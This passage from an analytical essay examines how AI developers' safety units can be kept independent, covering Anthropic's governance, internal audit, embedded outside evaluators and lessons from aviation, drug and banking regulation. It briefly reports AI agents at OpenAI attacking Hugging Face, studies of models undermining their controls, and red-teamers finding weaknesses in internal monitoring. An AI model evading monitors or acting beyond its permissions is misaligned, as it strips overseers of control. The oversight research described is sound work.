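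A safety unit also needs protection from the founders, because two of them run the business and others hold senior technical jobs. The Class F share doesn't provide it. The founders' 50.1% protects their decisions from shareholders who object, whether they decide to be cautious or to release a risky model.

Founders also have far more money at stake than trustees, who would lose nothing if refusing a launch lowered the share price. Each founder owns roughly 243 million Class A shares, worth about $23.6 billion at the first day's closing price of about $97. A 2% drop would cost each founder about $470 million on paper, or about $94 million counting only the fifth of the shares they intend to keep.

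Money need not be the main reason for a disagreement. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, AI that improves itself is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Founders who sincerely believe this may think that pausing that research would be bad for safety. An independent safety unit would be most useful in such a case because it could examine the argument without having built the company around it.

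The Responsible Scaling Officer does not fill this gap, because both people known to have held the job are among the seven founders who control the Class F share. The trust, the only part of the structure that outsiders run, has no formal role in appointing or protecting the officer.

### How the founders could overrule the trust

The trust's power to choose directors depends on the rules for changing or dissolving the trust. loops found that, under the charter in force before the offering, Anthropic could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one only with the trust's consent and the support of large majorities in several share classes. loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement contained another way for a large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust.

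Mowshowitz concludes from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The filing also covers what would happen if the Class T share disappeared, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even then, directors would have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose.

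A way to undo the arrangement is useful because trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or drift from the mission, and no owner could vote them out. Economists who study central banks have the same worry about irreversible commitments.

But a similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could win by voting. Requiring employees' support makes an override slower and more public than if the founders could act alone. Tying votes to charitable pledges also gives more weight to people who have given up some of their financial stake, though they could still side with founders they trust against trustees they have never met.

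### After the share offering

Anthropic priced 980 million Class A shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on Nasdaq the next day. They closed about 17% higher, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The underwriters then bought all the additional shares they had an option on, bringing the total raised to about $93.5 billion, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). About $91.6 billion of that went to Anthropic.

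At the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Its finances make that promise easier to keep than for most companies. The Irish Times put its cash at about $230 billion after the offering and a related private sale of shares. Anthropic has indicated that it probably won't need to sell more equity for the foreseeable future, so it has less need to please new investors before a launch.

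Anthropic's suppliers are harder to ignore. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, reported that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under mostly non-cancellable cloud computing agreements lasting seven to ten years. That works out to $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If Anthropic held back an important model, it would lose sales while most of these bills stayed the same. Its cash could cover the bills for about four years, so it could afford a delay of several months, but managers would still feel the cost.

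Google and Amazon are among Anthropic's largest shareholders and largest suppliers. They could influence the company even though their Class N shares carry almost no votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023 without depending on votes.

Gadinis expects the listing to produce much more information, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. He thinks this could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure. The information would also help the trustees, although investors are likely to ask about revenue more often than about a disputed test result.

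The founders' control can end, but not soon. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes back the Class F share 450 days later without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The trust would keep its right to choose directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any investor takeover of the board. Mowshowitz expects all this to happen well after the most drastic AI advances that Anthropic anticipates, so the founders will probably still have their 50.1% when the company faces its most dangerous release decisions.

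## What the unit can see, and who checks it from outside

Trustees, directors and safety officers can object only to dangers they know about. If managers send a safety unit only reassuring test results, the unit will approve a dangerous model even if it has a firm right to refuse.

Suppose a developer runs ten tests but gives its safety unit only nine reports, leaving out the one that shows a model could help someone build a weapon. The unit can refuse to certify the model until it receives the tenth report, but only if it knows about the test. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for instance, could not have demanded records of the message board that the company's agents built in May 2026 unless someone had told the committee that it existed.

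Outsiders usually know even less and can't tell whether the unit is really separate. In the worked example, a developer got 8 by being trusted and holding back, and 6 by launching without trust. Suppose outsiders can't tell a genuine unit from a sham, and their trust is worth 8 times the probability they assign to the unit being genuine. A developer with a genuine unit then does better than 6 only if that probability is above 75%. A developer with a sham unit gets the same trust and launches anyway, so it always ends up 6 ahead of a developer with a genuine one. Outsiders who understand this have good reason to doubt any separation they can't check.

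Internal auditors can discover what managers have left out and tell the board. Outside evaluators may also be able to tell the public.

### Internal audit

In a bank, lenders and traders take risks and are responsible for handling them. Risk managers set limits and watch whether lenders and traders keep to them. Internal auditors check whether both groups' controls work, and report to the board instead of to the executives who run the business.

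At an AI developer, the teams that build and sell models would correspond to the lenders and traders, and the safety unit would be closest to the risk managers. An internal auditor might compare the list of tests that staff ran with the list that reached the safety unit, or check that someone had recorded every time executives rejected the unit's advice, but would not decide whether a model was safe. Internal audit is standard in listed companies, but most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do not mention it.

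*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) covers what internal auditors at an AI developer should examine, who should employ them, how often they should conduct audits and what information they should have access to. Existing outside checks mostly concern particular model capabilities and information security. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but lets them choose who.

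Auditors could examine the models themselves, for example by checking whether safety tests reflect how a model really behaves. They could examine the systems around the models, such as logs, security and incident response. Or they could examine governance, including who approves releases and who can override a refusal to approve one. Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they require scarce experts and go out of date fastest. Governance audits rely mainly on documents and interviews, so they are cheaper and their findings stay current longer.

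A governance audit can also miss the real problem. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident-handling policies, but it had not fixed known security flaws, which attackers then used. A governance audit is probably still the most relevant kind for an AI developer that claims to have a separate safety unit, because it could reveal whether the chief executive had overruled the unit. The auditors would also need some technical evidence to tell whether the unit had seen the right tests.

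In-house auditors know the company well and can work without sending secrets outside, but outsiders may doubt their independence. A former safety researcher could also end up auditing controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it may not understand the technology as well and may want to sell the company other services. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal audit in 2018 and had moved most of it in-house by 2024.

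Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can stay with that executive. This protects secrets, but the specialists' conclusions then depend partly on what a company employee tells them.

Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers release major models roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take time from the staff who test the models. A special review after an incident takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had started one on 27 June 2026, when staff traced suspicious activity to their tests, it would have ended in August, after the agents had attacked Hugging Face. Software that checks logs continuously could have been fast enough,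 but someone would have to check the software too.

What auditors can conclude depends on what they see.

| Information | Examples | What auditors can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who is supposed to make a decision |
| Procedural | Testing methods, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure |
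| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | How models and security controls behave |

Technical information is the most dangerous to share, because a thief with a model's weights could run the model without safeguards. Developers can reduce the danger with secure rooms, time limits and different levels of access. For example, OpenAI once let Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, inspect the private reasoning of two models at a limited rate for a limited time. If auditors cannot see enough, they should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

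The proposal draws on other industries, and its ratings of each option are judgements rather than results from an AI developer that tried them. Internal audit does little to reassure outsiders because auditors report to the board. The board can choose not to act on a bad report or not to publish it, so outsiders may know no more than they did before the audit.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside a developer, with access to the developer's internal systems and staff. In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Dario Amodei pledged to let such evaluators into Anthropic. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same access the same day. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations.

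Anthropic gave its first contract to the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, evaluates models and tries to provoke them into misbehaving. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, which covered the September announcement.

METR followed in October. In a Reuters story carried by the broadcaster CNA, Anthropic said six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. It compares the arrangement to the way regulators permanently station inspectors in the largest banks.

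Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they can challenge in public. The top tier, which so far contains only METR, adds access close to an employee's. Most of Anthropic's evaluators therefore have much weaker rights than METR, and a developer could easily present its best arrangement as typical.

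### Evaluators inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for matters such as staff interviews, conflicts of interest and publication.

Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings.

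| Terms | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each agreed topic, but no internal Slack |
| Choice of evaluators | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and in many cases approves individual team members |
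| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR | Apollo and Transluce talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Funding | METR uses its own money | METR takes no payment, and OpenAI gives Apollo and Transluce tools and computing power |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings | Apollo plans two reports, while Transluce cannot publish results about models used only internally |
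| Redactions | Anthropic can require narrowly defined ones, which METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Duration | Under way since October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics argue that these terms fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also regard the terms as a retreat.

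The rules on interviews give OpenAI a good deal of control. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They cannot publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. The limit on publishing may prevent errors, since an employee can be mistaken or know only part of a story. But an employee who wants to report that managers ignored a warning may decide not to approach Apollo if managers will hear about it.

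Apollo has some protection against being misled or silenced. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions.

METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, including an analysis of internal incidents, but its study is narrower, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the six-week pilot as an initial exercise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it in early 2027 with a study that would give Transluce broader access for about eight weeks and cover how test results affect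 release decisions.

Mowshowitz notes that none of the four current projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This gap seems to matter more than the lack of access to Slack for judging whether the company's safety unit is independent. In Gomez and colleagues' terms, OpenAI is offering a lot of technical information and much less operational information. The assessors may learn how a model behaves without learning whether executives overruled the people who were worried about it. METR's agreement with Anthropic does cover Anthropic's practices.

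According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations do not yet have standards and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. It also has a reasonable concern about security, because every additional person with access to unreleased models gives thieves another target. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, though METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information.

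Even a short visit can be useful. Earlier in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had done the same at OpenAI.

A wider investigation needs more time. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had only six days on site. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong.

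### METR's report on research at Anthropic

The most important result of outside access so far came from a separate project at Anthropic. METR examined the company's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how quickly its models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. It had scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and about 15 interviews with key staff.

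METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One main piece of evidence was an index combining scores from many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

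METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of it, a number METR considered very uncertain. AI was mostly helping researchers, not working alone. In informal polls, employees who used the newest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because faster individual work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

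METR's figure was higher than the estimate of 1.7 times that Anthropic had already published, because inside access let METR include newer models that the company had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these models between July and October. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued that, apart from one jump, progress had not sped up.

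METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the estimate. The index may overstate real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further acceleration in the next year, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the project.

### The August risk report and the threshold

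Anthropic had described the acceleration more cautiously in its August risk report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger measures if the pace doubles.

METR published a review of that part of the risk report on the same day as its acceleration study. The study's estimate for October was about the level that Anthropic, in August, did not believe it had reached. METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought the argument missed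 the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

On 10 November, five days after METR's study, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The timing does not show that METR changed the company's mind. Anthropic relied partly on what it expected from future models, whereas METR had measured recent progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, had announced on 5 November that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had to consider what investors needed to know.

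METR's work gave outsiders a second opinion on a finding that Anthropic's executives had approved. If Anthropic had kept denying that it was near the threshold, it would have had to explain why it disagreed with people who had seen its data. But METR could not have made the company change its finding or stop any research.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that Anthropic could redact anything. METR could disclose only what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR acknowledged that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

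McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster." This is a serious argument, because evidence that research is speeding up may also show rivals how to speed up theirs. But a company with something to hide could say the same, and the public cannot tell the two cases apart.

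Redactions caused less trouble in 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its models and found the redactions "justified on balance". The acceleration study began before the embedded programme and was separate from it, so it does not show how well the October terms work. Those terms let Anthropic redact only narrow categories of information, which may not cover the reasons for faster progress. A disagreement over similar evidence would be a good test of METR's new rights.

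### Whether the evaluators are independent

On 18 September, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called in a public letter for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and the evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find.

The letter does not rule out a fixed fee, so Anthropic's payments to Accenture may satisfy it, provided Accenture has no other significant business with the company. But a consulting firm with a five-year contract will probably hope for another, which can make it reluctant to upset its client even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings. Company auditors have the same problem. Anthropic says it is paying directly because the work is urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from pooled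 or government funds.

METR avoids this problem by refusing payment and relying on donations. It had recently raised commitments of about $71 million, roughly a fourteenth of what Anthropic expects to invest in the Accenture project. But according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. An organisation that studies unreleased models can do little without such access, so a developer could pressure METR by threatening to withdraw it.

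So far, METR does not seem to have softened its findings for this reason. It criticised Anthropic's February report in May, and Anthropic gave it much greater access a few months later. But both companies choose their own evaluators, and either could choose a less critical one next time if it wanted an easier review. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations. METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect what the public believes about both.

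Personal ties are harder to assess. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such links could make evaluators lenient towards friends. Evaluators and company staff could also share beliefs about AI, which might lead METR to accept alarming evidence too readily. Its November report helped Amodei's case for slowing down, even though it embarrassed Anthropic. But few people understand these models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those who do have worked together, so a rule against all personal ties would exclude much of the available expertise.

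Goodfire has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work for OpenAI. An evaluator that reports mainly to the company's own researchers is more like a supplier than an inspector.

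A common fund could pay evaluators without letting any one developer reward a favourable report. Developers would also have to give up choosing their evaluators, for example by letting the fund's managers assign evaluators and replace them on a fixed schedule. An evaluator could then publish findings that a developer disliked without losing income or its next assignment, although the developer would still control access to its offices.

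## Evidence from aircraft, medicines, stock research and auditing

An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose lenient ones. The conflict of interest is more direct in four older industries, where employees make judgments that affect their own firm's sales. Boeing engineers certify Boeing aircraft, and quality staff at drug companies approve each batch of medicine. Analysts at investment banks rate the shares of companies that the banks want as clients, and the biggest accounting firms sell consulting as well as audits. A regulator oversees each arrangement, and there is a fair amount of evidence on how the staff behave under pressure.

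### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States, but it has too few engineers to check every part itself. Since the 1920s, American law has let the regulator delegate some of the work. Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) since 2009, which allows a unit of Boeing employees to make findings and issue certificates on the FAA's behalf.

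An expert panel's 2024 report on Boeing, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, describes the rules for delegated work. An employee who performs a delegated task is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. Boeing must give members of its ODA unit enough authority to do the job and protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

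On paper this is a strong separation, but Boeing hired the unit's members, set their pay and could dismiss them. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at Boeing, who reported directly to the agency. The ODA system let Boeing choose and manage these engineers.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee found in its final report, published in September 2020, that Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known about several problems and had not told the agency. One of them had asked colleagues about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, both of which later contributed to the crashes. The concern stayed inside Boeing, which did not adequately change the design.

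The committee also obtained a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the representatives who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Boeing had these results almost two years before the first crash. The survey does not show how many findings changed because of the pressure.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each person an aircraft designer selects for its unit. Supervisors who harass or interfere with unit members face civil penalties. The FAA also may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react, which were a central mistake with MCAS.

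Boeing made changes of its own. In 2019 its board set up a permanent safety committee and a product safety organisation. The organisation's head reports to both the committee and the chief engineer. In 2020 the board allowed the company to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligence compromised safety. In 2021 Boeing moved administration of the ODA unit away from design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it gave the ODA unit's members an ombudsperson.

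The 2020 law also created the FAA's expert panel, which read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A manager who resents an engineer's finding can give the engineer a small raise, or rank them near the top of the list for unpaid leave, without mentioning the finding. Some unit members also doubted that Boeing's reporting channels would protect people who used them.

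The panel's evidence has limits. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and confidentiality agreements kept proprietary information out of the report. The panel did not count how often managers had pressed someone to change a finding, so the size of the improvement since 2016 is unknown. The FAA nevertheless agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

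Pressure continued after the reforms. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the unit had pressed a unit member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found noncompliant, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. It is encouraging that the member had made an unwelcome finding and that the regulator learned about the pressure. The size of the fine is less encouraging, since it equalled less than half an hour of Boeing's 2024 revenue and also covered hundreds of other violations.

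The FAA can also take delegated work back, which is a stronger sanction. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. This slows deliveries and so delays payment, because Boeing receives much of an aircraft's price on delivery. In May 2025 the agency renewed Boeing's overall authorisation for three years. That September, it began letting the company issue final certificates for some aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors taking alternate weeks. Their results can then be compared, and it would be noticeable if Boeing's unit found far fewer faults in its weeks than the FAA found in its own.

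The regulator can do this because the authority is its own and it only delegates it to Boeing's unit. An AI developer's safety unit gets its authority from the chief executive or the board. If the unit becomes too compliant, no outside body can take that authority back, but the chief executive or board can do so if the unit annoys them by being too strict.

### Drug makers' quality units

American drug regulations give a factory's quality staff more explicit power than any AI safety framework gives a safety unit. Under 21 CFR 211.22, every manufacturer must have a quality control unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves the procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. It must have adequate laboratories, and it can review production records to check that someone has investigated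 every error. A production manager cannot lawfully ship a batch that the unit has rejected.

The manufacturer appoints the unit's members and can dismiss them, and the regulation sets no separate penalty for putting pressure on them. Instead, the law treats any drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules as adulterated, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can then have the drugs seized or seek a court order to stop production. Prosecutors can also charge senior managers who had the power to prevent a violation, without proving that they knew about it. The Supreme Court upheld this rule in 1975, in a case about rats in a food company's warehouse.

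The European Union makes a named individual responsible for certifying each batch of medicine. A manufacturer needs at least one Qualified Person, who must have the degree and practical experience that EU law requires. This person certifies in a register that each batch meets the law and the terms of the medicine's approval, and the company cannot sell the batch without that certification. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties, and some countries can also prosecute them.

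The employer can still dismiss a Qualified Person, but it has to tell the authorities who holds the position and inform them immediately if it replaces the person unexpectedly. A company with only one Qualified Person would also have to stop selling until it found another. If it were tempted to dismiss that person, it would therefore attract attention and lose money by doing so. A large company with several Qualified Persons can more easily ask a more agreeable one instead.

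One well-documented failure of the American system happened at GlaxoSmithKline's factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. In 2002, after the FDA had criticised the plant, the company sent a quality manager, Cheryl Eckard, to help fix it. She found serious problems, including different kinds of tablets mixed in the same bottles, and urged the company to stop shipments while it dealt with them. The company made her redundant in 2003. She took her evidence to the FDA and then sued under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government. In 2010 a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs, and the company agreed to pay $750 million. Eckard received about $96 million.

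Throughout this period, the plant had a quality unit with full legal authority to reject its products, but that authority did not help while managers ignored the people who found the faults. The company eventually paid because of an outside inspector, an employee with evidence, and a large financial reward for coming forward. This took seven years from Eckard's dismissal, which would be far too slow for an AI model that its developer may replace within months.

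Europe's system can fail even when everyone follows the rules. In 2018 regulators discovered that a Chinese manufacturer's valsartan, an ingredient in blood pressure medicines, contained a probable carcinogen called NDMA. The contamination began after the manufacturer changed its process in 2012. Qualified Persons had certified the contaminated batches because the required tests did not cover NDMA, and an honest, completely independent certifier would have made the same mistake. The European Medicines Agency estimated that there could be one extra case of cancer for every 5,000 patients who had taken the highest dose daily for seven years.

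It is hard to measure how much quality units help, because every manufacturer must have one, so there is no comparison group. An FDA task force reported in 2019 that of 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017, 62% did so after manufacturing or quality problems. That could mean that quality units often fail to prevent faults, or that they and the FDA often succeed in stopping faulty production.

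Quality units also have an easier job than an AI safety unit. They check whether a batch matches a specification that a regulator has already approved, and rejecting one batch usually costs a small part of a year's revenue. The regulator, rather than the quality unit, decides whether a new medicine is safe enough to sell, after reviewing clinical trials. An AI safety unit has a job closer to the regulator's, and its refusal can delay the company's main product.

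### Stock analysts and the 2003 settlement

Research on bank analysts comes closest to a controlled comparison. Investment banks employ analysts who advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell a company's shares. The banks also earn fees when companies issue shares or buy each other, and a company is unlikely to hire a bank whose analyst has just advised investors to sell its shares.

According to *Securities Research* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, investigators in the early 2000s found that bankers had evaluated analysts and influenced their pay, and that banks had implicitly promised favourable research to potential clients. In April 2003, ten banks settled with federal and state authorities for more than $1.4 billion. Two more accepted similar terms in 2004.

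The banks also accepted structural changes, detailed in *Addendum A* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Each bank still hired and dismissed its analysts, but investment bankers had no part in supervising them. The heads of research and investment banking could share a boss only if that boss had no direct responsibility for investment banking.

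A bank could still link analysts' pay to the results of the whole firm. But a significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measures of quality and accuracy, such as how well the analyst's ratings had predicted share prices. A committee that excluded bankers reviewed changes in ratings, before they took effect where practicable.

| Subject | Terms in 2003 | After a court changed them in 2010 |
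|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Separate lines for research and banking | Removed |
| Research budget | Set by senior managers without bankers' input, with a yearly review by the audit committee | Kept, without the yearly review |
| Pay | No input from bankers and no link to banking revenue | Removed |
| Contact with bankers | Barred, with exceptions that often required a lawyer or compliance officer to be present | Mostly kept |
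| Location | Research and banking physically separate | Kept |
| Which companies to cover | No input from bankers | Kept |

Most of the terms the court removed resembled rules that the industry's self-regulatory bodies had adopted for all firms. Those rules also barred bankers from supervising analysts or influencing their pay, and prohibited retaliation against analysts for unfavourable research. But they did not require bankers and analysts to be physically separated or keep bankers out of decisions on the research budget.

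### How much the settlement changed analysts' ratings

GAO reviewed ten studies of the settlement and the industry rules. Five of the six that examined whether analysts had become less optimistic found that they had. One study, covering January 1996 to June 2003, found that banks and brokers at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell, but only 3 by the end of the period. But most of this decline came before the settlement. It began in mid-2000, soon after the dot-com bubble burst, when analysts had many reasons for pessimism besides the reforms.

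A better test is whether analysts favour their own bank's clients over other companies. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) compared recommendations before the reforms (November 2000 to August 2002) and after them (September 2002 to December 2004). Before the reforms, analysts whose firm had recently underwritten a company's securities were more likely than others to recommend buying them. Afterwards this difference largely disappeared, although these analysts remained reluctant to issue negative ratings.

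In *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017) studied a longer period, 1998 to 2009, and compared the 12 sanctioned banks with banks outside the settlement. They also defined clients more broadly, counting companies that had hired the bank to issue debt or advise on a merger as well as those that had issued shares through it. They measured how far each rating was above or below the median rating of all analysts covering the same stock, and defined bias as the extra optimism of analysts whose bank had the company as a client.

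Before the settlement, analysts at both groups of banks were biased towards clients. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) reports that bias at the sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81% afterwards, and that the rest had gone by the end of 2009. Analysts at the other banks still strongly favoured clients, giving them more positive ratings and fewer negative ones.

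All these banks were subject to the industry rules, so the difference suggests that those rules did little by themselves. Corwin and colleagues argue that investigation and punishment made biased research riskier for the sanctioned banks. This is plausible, but those banks also had stricter separation, and the comparison cannot distinguish its effect from that of the penalties. The sanctioned banks were also not a random sample, since regulators and journalists had singled them out and they had reputations to rebuild.

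The bias that remained at sanctioned banks just after the settlement came from analysts who already worked there. The new analysts who gradually replaced them showed none. At the other banks, old and new analysts were equally biased. Larocque takes this as a sign that the sanctioned banks changed their culture, hiring or training. Moving people into a separate unit may therefore not be enough to change their habits. An AI developer that staffed a safety unit with former product managers might have to wait several years for the full benefit.

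*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared American analysts who had ties to a merger with similarly tied analysts in other countries. After the settlement, optimism over the 180 days around a merger announcement fell significantly more among the American analysts. This difference makes it less likely that a worldwide change in mood explains the whole improvement. However, the evidence for the 90 days before the announcement was mixed, so the result depends on the period chosen.

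Inspection and enforcement records are broadly consistent with what Corwin and colleagues found in the ratings, though the numbers are small. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises brokers, and its predecessors examined compliance with the settlement's terms 36 times between 2005 and 2010. They found deficiencies in eight of those examinations, mostly in disclosures, though one bank's filter had failed to block messages between bankers and analysts for almost nine months. GAO also counted ten enforcement actions over conflicts between research and banking in those years. The five against settlement banks were largely about disclosure. Of the five against other firms, three were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay.

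### The price of independent research

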